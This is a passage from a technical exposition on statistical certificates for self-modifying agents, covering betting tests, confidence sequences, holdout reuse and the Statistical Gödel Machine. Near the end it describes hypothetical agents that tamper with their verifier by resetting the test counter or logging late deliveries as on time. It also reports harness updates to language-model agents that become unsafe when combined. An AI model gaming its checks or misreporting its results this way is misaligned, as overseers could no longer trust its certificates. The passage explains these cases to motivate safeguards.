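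In *Empirical Error Bounds for Monte Carlo Search*, Mern and Kochenderfer (2021) explain that many Monte Carlo searches have theoretical error bounds, but that these contain quantities the agent does not know, such as the true value of the best action. They propose bounds that an agent can compute from the search results, assuming that rewards are bounded, the simulator is exact and the estimates converge to the value of the search policy. One bound limits the probability that an action's estimated value is too high by a given amount. Another limits the probability that a particular alternative is better than the recommended action. By the union bound, an agent with ten actions would have to add up nine of these probabilities to limit the probability that at least one alternative is better.

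The bounds were tested on a choice between ten random payoffs and on a small navigation task. The most general bounds held in every setting but were fairly loose. An estimate based on Student's t was much closer to the true error probability, but in the first task it was sometimes too low. A fast search can therefore provide some information about its reliability, but with less precision or weaker guarantees than one would like.

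### Dividing the risk among the parts of a model

An agent can also make claims about the environment instead of about policies. The statistical model checker of Ashok and colleagues does this for systems with finitely many states. It simulates the system and estimates the probability of each transition, meaning a move from one state to another after a given action. It subtracts Hoeffding's margin from each observed frequency to get a lower bound on the transition's probability. It then calculates a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal by assigning all the leftover probability to the worst possible outcome, and an upper bound by assigning it to the best.

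Only the transition estimates use up the risk budget. If they are all correct, everything the algorithm calculates from them is correct too, for every policy at once. A system with 500 states and two actions in each has $2^{500}$ (about $10^{150}$) policies that choose one action per state, but only 1,000 pairs of a state and an action. If no transition has a probability below 0.1, each pair leads to at most ten next states, so there are at most 10,000 transitions. With a budget of 10%, each transition gets a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, and its margin is only about 2.2 times as wide as it would be for a single claim. However, small errors in many transitions can add up to a large error in the final result.

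Ashok and colleagues' algorithm alternates between simulating and calculating, and gives the $i$th round a share $\delta_i = \delta/2^i$ of the risk. This keeps the total risk within $\delta$ however many rounds there are, but halving the share each round can keep the margin from shrinking to zero. If a transition gets $c$ new observations per round, it has $ci$ observations after $i$ rounds, but $\ln(1/\delta_i)$ also grows linearly with $i$, so the margin never falls below $\sqrt{\ln 2/(2c)}$, which is about 0.06 for 100 observations per round. To get below that limit, either the rounds must get longer or the shares must shrink more slowly, as $\delta/(i(i+1))$ does. Ashok and colleagues leave the length of the rounds open, and prove that some choice of lengths makes the final interval as narrow as the user wants.

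The algorithm ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 combinations of systems and properties. When it was given only a lower limit on the transition probabilities, the interval was narrower than 0.1 in 6 cases and gave no information in 5. When it was also given the number of possible next states for each action, the interval was narrower than 0.1 in all 16. The error budget covered the transitions in both versions, so the large difference came from the extra information about the system. Without the number of next states, the algorithm has to allow for outcomes it has not sampled.

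Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, apply the same idea to games that an agent knows only through a simulator. They want to limit how much a player could gain by switching to another strategy. The uncertainty comes from chance events such as dice rolls, whose probabilities the agent has to estimate. After $t$ simulated games, the margin for a chance event with $a$ possible outcomes that has come up $s$ times is

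$$\sqrt{\frac{a \ln 2 + \ln(t^2 \, C_t \, p)}{2s}},$$

where $C_t$ is the number of chance events found so far and $p$ is the number of players. The formula is a union bound with several lists of claims inside it. The term $a \ln 2$ covers all $2^a$ sets of outcomes, and the factors $C_t$ and $p$ cover the chance events and the players. The factor $t^2$ makes the risk shrink as the games continue.

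With this margin, the bounds hold for every combination of strategies after $t$ games with probability at least $1 - 2/t^2$. This gives no guarantee after the first game, but the risks of error from the thousandth game onwards add up to about 0.2%. In experiments, Zhang and Sandholm obtained useful bounds while exploring only a small fraction of the game.

The factor $t^2$ puts a logarithm of $t$ into the margin, and some such term is provably unavoidable. Suppose a player can choose between a sure payoff of 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability slightly above or slightly below 1/2. If the difference is on the order of $\sqrt{\ln t / t}$, then after $t$ trials any method mistakes one case for the other with probability at least a fixed power of $1/t$. A method whose failure probability falls faster than that must therefore allow for an error of this size.

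## What if the agent picks its claims, or stops sampling, after seeing results?

The certificates described so far require the agent to fix its policy and its number of runs before it sees any results. An agent that is short of time will want to stop sampling as soon as the results are good enough, and to use early results to choose which claims to test next. If it does either with these certificates, the chance of a false bound can rise far above $\delta$.

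### Stopping when the numbers look good

Suppose a planner gets the robot back to its depot on exactly half of all days. The robot computes Hoeffding's bound $L$ at $\delta = 0.05$ after every simulated day, and stops as soon as $L$ exceeds 0.5, which makes the bound false. The probability of a false bound on any given day is at most 1.6%, but the probability that at least one bound has been false is above 5% after 60 days and roughly 10% after 1,000 days. If there is no limit on the number of simulated days, it is 100%.

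To see why, suppose the robot looks only at widely spaced times, each a thousand times later than the last. Nearly all the days in each average are then new, so the looks are almost independent. Hoeffding's margin is about 2.4 standard errors for this planner, and each average has about a 0.7% chance of landing at least that far above the truth, so over infinitely many looks this is certain to happen eventually.

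The law of the iterated logarithm describes how large these errors get. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one run and is not zero, then with probability one

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{\bar X_n - V(\pi)}{\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\ln n\,/\,n}} = 1,$$

so the running average comes close to $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln\ln n/n}$ above $V(\pi)$ infinitely often. Hoeffding's margin has a constant in place of $\ln\ln n$, so these errors eventually outgrow it.

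That takes about $e^{1/\delta}$ runs, or 500 million, for the planner above. For one whose utility has a standard deviation of 0.10, it takes a number of runs with about $10^{32}$ digits, because Hoeffding's margin is very loose there. Student's t has a tighter margin and fails much sooner. The problem is common in practice. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, note that companies often monitor online experiments continuously with methods that assume a fixed sample, and Sengupta points out that self-evolving agents inspect their own statistics every round.

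One repair is to treat each look at the results as a separate claim and divide $\delta$ among the looks. If the look after $n$ runs gets a share of $\delta/(n(n+1))$, the margin after 1,000 runs rises from 0.039 to 0.092. The margin rises less if the agent looks only when the number of runs has doubled and keeps the latest bound in between. The tenth doubling, at 1,024 runs, then gets a share of $\delta/110$, which gives a margin of 0.061. The number of looks grows only with $\ln n$, so for large $n$ the margin shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that the law of the iterated logarithm prevents any method that stays valid at every sample size from shrinking its margin faster.

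### Betting scores and Ville's inequality

The other repair lets the agent look after every run. Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be the differences in utility between a candidate and the incumbent on paired runs, each between $-1$ and $1$. The robot wants to test the claim that the candidate is better, which is false if the true mean of $X$ is zero or less. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate in every pair, with $0 < \lambda < 1$. The gambler's wealth after $n$ pairs is the betting score

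$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^n (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

No factor is below $1-\lambda$, so the score never becomes negative. If the claim is false, then whatever the first $n$ pairs were,

$$E[W_{n+1} \mid X_1,\dots,X_n] = W_n\big(1 + \lambda E[X_{n+1} \mid X_1,\dots,X_n]\big) \le W_n.$$

A process with this property is a supermartingale: its expected next value is never above its present one. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 satisfies

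$$\Pr[\,W_n \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } n\,] \le \delta.$$

To prove it, let the gambler stop betting as soon as the score reaches $1/\delta$. Stopping cannot raise the expected score, so it is still at most 1 after any number $N$ of pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the score has reached $1/\delta$ by then is at most $\delta$. This holds for every $N$, so the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\delta$ is also at most $\delta$.

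The robot can therefore check the score after every pair and accept the claim as soon as the score reaches $1/\delta$. This test is anytime-valid, meaning that the bound on its failure probability holds however often the robot looks and whenever it stops. The proof requires only that each pair have an expected value of at most zero given the earlier ones, so the pairs need not be independent.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the score must reach 20. A win ($X = 1$) multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss ($X = -1$) by 0.8. Since $1.2^{16} = 18.5$ and $1.2^{17} = 22.2$, seventeen straight wins are enough, and each loss takes about 1.2 more wins to make up. A robot that had planned exactly five pairs could accept after five straight wins, because a candidate with no advantage wins all five at most 3.1% of the time.

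A stake of 0.2 suits smaller advantages. If the candidate wins 60% of pairs and loses the rest, the score grows fastest at this stake and takes about 150 pairs on average to reach 20. An exact binomial test with a fixed sample needs a little over 200 pairs for a 90% chance of acceptance. The betting test is usually quicker, but one time in ten it needs more than 300 pairs.

The wrong stake can make the test miss a real improvement. If the candidate wins only 55% of pairs, the score with $\lambda = 0.2$ tends to shrink, because the losses together reduce it slightly more than the wins raise it. Wu and colleagues calculate that a test with this stake and $\delta = 0.05$ detects such an improvement only 28.7% of the time if it checks the score at 32, 128 and 512 pairs.

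The agent can avoid relying on one stake by dividing the initial unit among several and adding up the results, which still gives a supermartingale. With four equal parts, the total reaches 20 if any one of the stakes would have turned a full unit into 80, and it may get there sooner if the others contribute. The agent may also change $\lambda$ from pair to pair based on earlier pairs, but it may not wait for the results and then use the $\lambda$ that would have earned the most.

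Betting also helps with the paired comparison of route planners, where the empirical Bernstein bound could not certify an advantage of 0.02 from 1,000 pairs at $\delta = 0.01$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the score grows by about 1.7% per pair and typically reaches 100 after about 270 pairs. No valid test could reliably accept with fewer than about 230 pairs, because so few pairs cannot rule out a 2% rate of total failures ($X = -1$), which would cancel the advantage.

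### Confidence sequences

A betting score can also produce a lower bound on $V(\pi)$. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up one game for each possible value $m$ of the mean, all played on the same runs. If $X_i$ is now the utility of run $i$, between 0 and 1, the score in game $m$ is

$$W_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^n \big(1 + \lambda(X_i - m)\big).$$

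A high score is evidence that $V(\pi)$ is above $m$. The agent sets $L_n$ to the smallest $m$ whose score is still below $1/\delta$. This bound can exceed $V(\pi)$ only if the score in the game for the true value has reached $1/\delta$, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta$. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that, for a given mean, every nonnegative score that starts at 1 and keeps the same expected value has this product form, with some rule for choosing the stakes.

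The bounds $L_1, L_2, \dots$ form a confidence sequence:

$$\Pr[\,L_n \le V(\pi) \text{ for every } n\,] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Ordinary certificates satisfy only the weaker condition that for every $n$, $\Pr[L_n \le V(\pi)] \ge 1-\delta$. The stronger condition, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes, moves "for every" inside the probability, requiring $\Pr[\text{for every } n,\ L_n \le V(\pi)] \ge 1-\delta$. Howard and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to validity at any stopping time, even one chosen with hindsight. The agent may also keep the highest bound it has seen, because the bounds are all true simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

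Hoeffding's bound has an anytime-valid version too. By Hoeffding's lemma, the product of the factors $\exp(\lambda(X_i - V) - \lambda^2/8)$ is a supermartingale. Applying Ville's inequality to it instead of Markov's gives a margin that holds at every $n$:

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

If the agent expects to stop at about $n_0$ runs, it can choose $\lambda = \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/n_0}$. The margin at $n_0$ runs then equals Hoeffding's, so being free to stop earlier or later does not widen it there. At other sample sizes the margin is wider than Hoeffding's, and it never falls below half its value at $n_0$, however many runs the agent adds.

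To make the margin shrink to zero, Howard and colleagues divide the sample sizes into epochs, each twice as long as the last, tune a bound of this kind for each epoch, and spread $\delta$ over the epochs. For utilities between 0 and 1, one version has the margin

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(5.2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The table compares the margins at $\delta = 0.05$. Only the last two columns allow the agent to stop whenever it likes.

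| Runs | Hoeffding, fixed sample | Tuned to 1,000 runs | Spread over epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0194 | 0.0021 |

The bound in the last column needs about 2,650 runs to reach the margin that Hoeffding's bound reaches with 1,000. Howard and colleagues recommend numerical versions over this formula, and report that one of them stays within twice the usual fixed-sample width over five orders of magnitude of sample size. They also warn that tightening a bound at some sample sizes always loosens it at others. An agent that knows roughly how long it will sample should therefore tune its bound to that range, even if another bound would be tighter in the long run.

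### Testing a claim on the data that suggested it

Anytime-valid tests do not protect an agent that tests claims on the same data it used to choose them. Suppose the robot has to guess each morning which of two bridges will be open, and the answer is a coin flip, so every policy has an expected success rate of 0.5. The robot has records of 1,000 days and generates 1,001 random rules that guess the bridge from the date and weather. It scores each rule on the recorded days, reverses the rules that were right less than half the time, and takes a majority vote of all 1,001.

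After the reversals, the average rule is right on 51.3% of the recorded days, and the vote is right on about 79%. If the robot divides $\delta = 0.05$ among the 1,001 rules and the vote, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.72. That bound is false because the robot chose the vote after seeing the recorded days. Different days would have led to different reversals, so the correction has to cover $2^{1001}$ possible votes instead of one.

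The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples after the agent has fixed the claim. On 1,000 new days, the vote would be right about half the time. In a simulator, fresh samples require only computation and new random seeds. Wu and colleagues show that new random draws from a fixed pool of test items give a valid certificate for the pool's average, even when they include items that came up before.

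Samples from the world may be limited. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) starts from the problem that if an agent has $m$ claims, each suggested by earlier results, and every claim needs fresh samples, the agent can use only one $m$th of its data for each. If it had listed the claims in advance, it could have used the same data for all of them. People often reuse the data anyway. In Kaggle's public competitions, entrants could repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one test set. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing these scores with scores on an unused test set often revealed significant overfitting.

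The agent can also use a bound that covers every policy the data might suggest, as with the list of route planners. For the $2^{1001}$ possible votes, the margin is 0.59 and the certificate is 0.20, which is correct but too weak to be useful. This approach gives useful certificates when the class of policies is small or simple enough.

### Reusing a holdout set

A holdout set is a set of samples kept aside for checking claims. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent can safely reuse a holdout set if it learns little about the set from each check. If all the answers the agent has received from the set fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers. If the agent's other inputs are fixed, its next claim is therefore one of at most $2^k$ possible claims, and the union bound can cover them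 all.

The SparseValidate method uses this argument to save samples. The agent proposes claims based on its own training data and learns only whether each one passes or fails on the holdout set. The method stops after a set number of failures, which reduces the number of possible sequences of answers. If the agent makes 1,000 claims and at most 10 may fail, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ possible sequences, compared with about $10^{301}$ without the limit. A holdout set of 3,200 samples is then enough to ensure with 95% probability that the holdout average overstates none of the 1,000 expected utilities by more than 0.1. With fresh samples for each claim, the agent would need about 500 per claim, or 500,000 in total.

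Thresholdout, their other method, also gives numerical answers. For each policy it does the following.

1. It compares the policy's average utility on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise, and uses up one unit of a budget for overfitting.
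4. When the budget is empty, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means changing any single sample in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any answer. Claims the agent derives from these answers cannot depend much on any one sample either, and Dwork and colleagues prove that this keeps holdout averages close to true expected values.

In theory, Thresholdout tolerates far more failures than SparseValidate. With a holdout set of $n$ samples, the number it tolerates grows almost in proportion to $n^2$ instead of $n$. But the constants in the proof are large. For 1,000 claims, 10 failures, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout samples, so testing claims on fresh samples would take far fewer samples. Thresholdout may work well with a much smaller holdout set, but an agent that relied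 on this would not have the guarantee.

A method that has to answer every question accurately, whether or not the agent has overfitted, can also handle only a limited number of questions. According to the 2014 paper, adding independent noise to each answer lets an agent ask on the order of $n^2$ questions about $n$ samples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer many more. An agent with a fast simulator can avoid these problems by drawing fresh samples.

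### Conditional validity

Fresh samples satisfy a more general condition. Let $\mathcal{G}_k$ be everything the agent has seen before its $k$th test begins, including the claim and its share $\delta_k$ of the risk budget. The test is conditionally valid if, whenever the claim is false,

$$\Pr[\text{claim } k \text{ passes} \mid \mathcal{G}_k] \le \delta_k.$$

In words, given everything seen before the test, a false claim passes with probability at most its share of the budget. If every test satisfies this, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most the total budget $\delta$. To prove it, average the inequality over everything the agent might have seen:

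$$\Pr[\text{claim } k \text{ is false and passes}] \le E[\delta_k].$$

The union bound adds these probabilities. The total is at most $\delta$, provided the shares sum to at most $\delta$ whatever results come in.

The claims can therefore depend on earlier results. For example, the robot might test a variation of the last planner that passed, or drop a line of research after two failures. This makes the tests dependent, but the proof requires only that each new test limits the risk given the results so far. The shares may also depend on earlier results, as long as the agent fixes each one before its test begins.

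Testing the vote on the recorded days is the most extreme violation of the condition. Once the robot has seen those days, the test is no longer random, and a false claim passes with probability 1.

Extending a sample after a near miss also violates it. Suppose a planner with a true success rate of 0.5 succeeds on 538 of 1,000 days, one short of what Hoeffding's bound requires at $\delta = 0.05$ to certify a rate above 0.5. If the robot adds 100 days and recomputes the bound from all 1,100, it needs only 53 successes in the new days, which has a 31% chance of happening. The robot could instead test the claim on the 100 new days alone, with a new share of the budget. If it had used a betting score from the start, it could have continued the original test.

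### Hoeffding races

An agent that compares many policies usually wants to stop testing the bad ones early. *Hoeffding Races* (Maron and Moore, 1993) introduced a way to do this for machine learning models, which concentrates computation on telling the better ones apart. In a race between planners, the robot simulates all of them and regularly computes upper and lower bounds on each one's expected utility. It drops any planner whose upper bound falls below another's lower bound.

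In a race, the robot uses the results to decide when to stop running each planner, then makes a claim about the planner that did best. If there are $K$ planners and the robot looks at the results each time the number of runs doubles, it can allow each bound at the $j$th look an error probability of $\delta/(2K\,j(j+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over both bounds for every planner at every look. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the bounds are true, in which case the robot never drops the best planner and the winner's bound is true.

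Suppose there are 100 planners. One has an expected utility of 0.72, nine have 0.70 and ninety have 0.50. At $\delta = 0.05$, the race typically eliminates the ninety at 0.50 by 1,024 runs each and the nine at 0.70 by about 131,000 runs each. It takes about 1.4 million runs in total. A single comparison planned in advance, with a margin of 0.01 for every planner, would take about 41,500 runs of each planner, or 4.1 million in total.

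The race is valid only for planners that the robot entered before seeing their results. Suppose the robot notices halfway through that one leader is good in rain and another in heavy traffic, and combines them into a new planner. The new planner may join the race, but it needs its own share of the risk, and its bounds can use only days simulated after the robot designed it. The robot designed it to do well on the earlier days, so its average over those days would be too high, for the same reason that the score of the 1,001 voting rules was.

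## Can sampled certificates replace proofs in an agent that modifies itself?

Suppose the delivery robot can rewrite any of its software except the part that tests and installs changes. It could use certificates where the Gödel machine uses proofs, and replace the incumbent only when a test on fresh samples shows that a candidate is better. This lets the robot adopt improvements that it could never prove. It also limits the probability that the robot ever makes a false commitment, meaning that it adopts a candidate no better than the incumbent. But the robot loses several guarantees that a proof would provide.

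### Earlier rules for adopting only tested changes

The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Russell Greiner's algorithm PALO improved a problem solver by hill-climbing. PALO ran the current version and a set of small variations on randomly drawn problems, and moved to a variation as soon as a bound like Hoeffding's showed that it was better. It stopped when the bounds showed that no variation was better by more than a chosen $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every move was an improvement and no variation of the final version was more than $\varepsilon$ better. Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong's COMPOSER used similar hill-climbing to choose control rules for a planner. Its test assumed roughly normal averages, so its error probability was only approximate, as with Student's t.

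*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance sampling to estimate, from records of earlier policies, how well a candidate policy would have done. It adopts the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its expected utility exceeds a floor the user has chosen. Each test has a failure probability of at most $\delta$, provided the environment stays the same and the earlier policies sometimes took the actions the candidate would take. The method can run repeatedly, but Wu and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each run is not a guarantee for the agent's lifetime.

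Feng and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem for regulators who approve successive updates to medical software that uses machine learning. If a regulator approves any update whose expected utility is at most 0.01 below the current version's, twenty updates could lower expected utility by 0.20 in total. This gradual decline is called bio-creep. Feng and colleagues' rules guard against it by comparing updates with models approved earlier and limiting either the number of bad approvals or their share of all approvals.

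### Propose, freeze, reserve, test, commit

Wu and colleagues proposed the Statistical Gödel Machine in October 2025 and had revised it by September 2026. It requires each candidate to be strictly better than the incumbent and sets one risk budget for the agent's whole lifetime. It handles each candidate in five steps.

1. A proposer suggests a candidate. It may use any method and everything the agent has seen so far, and it may screen candidates on a few cheap runs.
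2. The agent freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the utility function and the test.
3. The agent reserves a share $\delta_k$ of its risk budget for this test, the $k$th it has opened.
4. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on fresh pairs of samples.
5. It commits to the candidate if the test passes, and otherwise keeps the incumbent. It does not get the reserved share back in either case.

If the robot has a budget of $\delta = 0.05$ and gives test $k$ the share $\delta/(k(k+1))$, the first test gets 0.025 and the second gets 0.0083. A betting score must then reach 40 in the first test and 120 in the second. With a stake of 0.2, a candidate that wins 60% of pairs and loses the rest typically reaches these scores in about 180 and 240 pairs.

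Screening uses none of the budget because the agent cannot commit to a candidate based on screening results. The robot could screen 1,000 candidates on four days each and open a test only for the few that look best. The 2025 version presented this as an improvement over giving every round of proposals a share of the budget. In the revision, Wu and colleagues treat it as one valid way to divide the budget, with no general advantage over the others.

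The default test in the 2025 version had two flaws. It multiplied the betting scores of successive candidates into one running score, and accepted a candidate whenever that score had reached $1/\delta$. Suppose a good candidate raises the score to 20 at $\delta = 0.05$, and the next candidate behaves exactly like the new incumbent. Every pair is then a tie, the score stays at 20, and the agent commits to a candidate that is no better. Ville's inequality does not rule this out, because it applies only if the first candidate was no improvement either. The test also staked the entire score on every pair, so one pair with the worst possible difference would have reduced the score to zero permanently. In the revision, each test starts from a score of 1 and stakes less of it on each pair.

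### The probability of ever making a false commitment

Let $\pi_k$ be the incumbent and $\pi'_k$ the candidate in the $k$th test, and let $\mu_k = V(\pi'_k) - V(\pi_k)$ be the true improvement. The theorem assumes that the tests are conditionally valid, as in the previous section, so that whatever the agent has seen before the $k$th test, a candidate with $\mu_k \le 0$ passes with probability at most $\delta_k$. It also assumes that the shares satisfy $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots \le \delta$ whatever the test results. Then the probability that the agent ever makes a false commitment is at most $\delta$.

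The proof is the one already given for conditionally valid tests. The agent freezes both versions before the test, so the fresh samples cannot affect whether $\mu_k \le 0$. A false commitment in test $k$ therefore has probability at most $E[\delta_k]$, and by the union bound

$$\Pr[\text{any false commitment}] \le \sum_k E[\delta_k] = E\Big[\sum_k \delta_k\Big] \le \delta.$$

Each commitment changes the incumbent and may change the proposer that suggests the next candidate. The proof allows for this because each test limits the risk given the agent's state at that time. The proof holds even if earlier commitments were wrong.

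A corollary follows if the utility function and the distribution of outcomes stay the same. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every commitment is a true improvement, and the agent keeps the incumbent the rest of the time. Its expected utility then never decreases:

$$V(\pi_1) \le V(\pi_2) \le V(\pi_3) \le \cdots$$

The corollary fails if the distribution changes between tests. Suppose the robot tests planners on snowy days in winter and on dry days in summer. It replaces its dry-weather planner with a snow planner in December and switches back in June. Each switch is an improvement when the robot makes it, but after the second, the robot has the same planner it started with. The corollary also fails if the tests allow a small deterioration, as the bio-creep example shows.

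The agent must also test the complete system it will run, because updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study updates to the memory, prompts, skills and tools of language-model agents. In one example, a rule lets authorised people access listed bank accounts. One update authorises Bob and another adds an account to the list. Each is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, Zhang and colleagues examined 157 pairs of updates that were each safe and preserved usefulness alone. Combining them caused a safety violation in 22 pairs (14%). The figure was 2 of 11 on a second benchmark and 19 of 1,243 on a third. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every smaller combination was safe.

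An agent that tests two updates separately against the same incumbent and then installs both has no certificate for the combination. The five steps avoid this because the agent commits to the first update before it tests the second, so the second test compares complete systems. But the test measures only average utility over the sampled situations, so if Bob almost never asks about that account, the combination may raise the average and pass.

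### Four things the Gödel machine had

The Gödel machine's target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, but the statistical test compares the candidate only with the incumbent. The agent may therefore adopt a slight improvement that prevents it from reaching much larger ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the first update is a real improvement, but the updated agent can no longer generate any modification good enough to qualify. A proof of the target theorem would have to account for that loss, but no test on short simulated runs can, because the loss consists of improvements the agent would have found later.

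The theorem also does not guarantee progress, because an agent that rejects every candidate makes no false commitments. The Gödel machine did not guarantee progress either, but each of its rewrites was optimal given its axioms, whereas a commitment here shows only that one version is better than another.

A third gap is that the certificates do not limit severe losses. The budget limits the probability of a false commitment, but a commitment that lowers expected utility by 0.001 counts the same as one that lowers it by 0.5. A change that does raise expected utility can also make the worst outcomes worse. A planner with an expected utility of 0.72 could leave the robot stranded more often than one with 0.70, and an agent that cares specifically about being stranded needs a separate certificate for how often that happens.

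The Gödel machine could rewrite everything, including its proof searcher, because it had to prove that a rewrite was useful before running it. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the agent must not be able to modify the verifier, which is the code that draws the samples, measures utility, tracks the budget and installs candidates. Otherwise, an ordinary test could approve a change that destroys the guarantee. Suppose a candidate plans slightly better routes and also resets the count of tests to zero after each one. The reset does not affect parcel deliveries, so the candidate passes because of its better routes. Every later test then gets the first share of the budget, 0.025. If the agent tests 100 useless candidates after that, and each independently passes with that probability, the probability of at least one false commitment is 92% instead of 5%.

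Some self-modifying agents already have such a boundary but no certificates. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets a language model rewrite its own harness and its strategy for rewriting it. The code that runs this outer process is frozen, and the agent controls neither the evaluation signals nor the split between training and held-out tasks. Zhou reports gains of 15 to 39 percentage points on four text-based games, and none on a game that was too hard for the underlying model. The boundary keeps the agent from tampering with its scores, but each score is still an estimate from a limited number of runs.

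Besides protected code, the verifier needs a source of utility measurements that candidates can influence only by doing better. A robot that recorded its own deliveries could learn to record late parcels as on time, and its certificates would then be valid only for the recorded utility.

### Two tests with known answers

Counting false commitments requires knowing the true expected utility of every version of the agent. In Wu and colleagues' numerical task, the agent approximates integrals with Simpson's rule, and its policy is the number of intervals, which has seven possible settings. Its utility is the fraction of 36 integrals that it computes to within a given tolerance. The exact integrals have simple formulas, so Wu and colleagues can calculate the true utility of every setting. Each proposal moves one or two settings up or down at random.

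With a tolerance of 0.001, agents using screening alone lowered their true utility at least once in 76.5% of 2,000 trajectories, where a trajectory is one agent's whole series of proposals. Agents with certificates made no false commitments in 2,000 trajectories, which puts the rate below 0.15% at 95% confidence, but they needed 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Agents that tested every candidate at the full 5%, without dividing the budget, also made no false commitments and needed fewer evaluations than agents with certificates. In this task, the fresh test provided all the observed benefit, and the correction for repeated tests only increased the number of evaluations.

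Those two methods differ on the synthetic task. In each of 40 rounds, a random process generates a candidate whose true improvement is a large gain, a small gain of 0.05, nothing, or a loss of 0.10. The agent sees only results of $+1$ or $-1$, whose mean is that improvement. It screens each candidate on four results, and if at least three are positive, it runs a betting test on up to 512 new ones. The table covers 2,000 trajectories per row, with a 25% chance of a large gain in each round. A commitment is false if it does not raise utility, and harmful if it lowers utility.

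| Large gain | Test | Trajectories with a false commitment | Trajectories with a harmful commitment | Mean final utility | Mean results used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% each time | 3.95% | 0.05% | 1.303 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | 5% over all tests | 0.15% | 0% | 1.254 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% each time | 3.95% | 0.05% | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | 5% over all tests | 0.15% | 0% | 0.031 | 6,737 |

In two further settings, where earlier gains made later ones more likely, the rates of false commitment were 3.35% and 3.90% without a shared budget, and 0.20% and 0.15% with one.

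Testing each candidate at 5% led to few errors over 40 rounds because few candidates with no effect reached the test, and those rarely passed. About 12 of the 40 candidates have no effect, and about four of those get past the screening. The agent checks the betting score at only three points (32, 128 and 512 results), so a candidate with no effect passes the test about 1% of the time. With about four such candidates, the chance of a false commitment over the 40 rounds is roughly 4%. An agent that proposed useless changes for thousands of rounds would make many more false commitments.

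Nearly all the errors the shared budget prevented were harmless. Without it, only one trajectory in 2,000 included a change that lowered utility, and the other false commitments had no effect. But the stricter tests also rejected true improvements. Average final utility was 4% lower with the shared budget when the large gains were 0.25 and about three quarters lower when they were 0.10, even though the agents used more samples.

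An established procedure for dividing an error budget over a stream of tests gave exactly the same results. Wu and colleagues therefore present their contribution as a protocol for self-modification, not as a new statistical method.

### What remains certified after the revision

In the revision, Wu and colleagues also test the protocol on ImageNet-100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 categories. The candidate and the incumbent classify the same randomly drawn images, and the test counts only images that exactly one of them gets right. If the candidate is no better, it is right on at most half of these on average, so a binomial calculation gives an upper limit on its chance of passing. Wu and colleagues allowed two attempts and fixed that limit in advance. The agent committed to one candidate, which gained 11.9 percentage points, and rejected the other.

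The whole protocol worked on trained models in that run, but two decisions are too few to tell whether the error rate is right. The certificate also covers only the pool the images came from, not other photographs.

Several learning results that the 2025 version reported as certified no longer count as certified in the revision. One was that smaller training batches raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, from 85.5% to 87.85% over 25 pairs of training runs. The revision gives an empirical Bernstein lower bound on this gain of about −80 percentage points. Certifying a 2.35-point gain with Hoeffding's inequality at $\delta = 0.1$ would take about 8,300 pairs, because the difference between two accuracies can range from −100 to 100 points. The gain is almost certainly real, since it is more than 13 times its standard error, but the runs do not provide a positive lower bound that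 holds for every distribution.

In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, average reward rose by 513 over 19 pairs of training runs. The 2025 version divided the differences in reward by 600 to put them on a scale from −1 to 1, although one difference was 1,345. With unscaled rewards, neither the Hoeffding bound nor the empirical Bernstein bound rises above zero at any point in the 19 pairs.

Wu and colleagues also now treat a 40-round learning run as exploratory. In round 21 the average improvement was 0.606 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it came from only 10 or 12 pairs. Hoeffding's lower bound is between −0.34 and −0.23, depending on the number of pairs and how the budget was divided. The revision keeps the 2025 version's best-known result, a gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, as a historical figure, with a note that its curve of budget use is schematic, not measured.

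### When a modification changes the data

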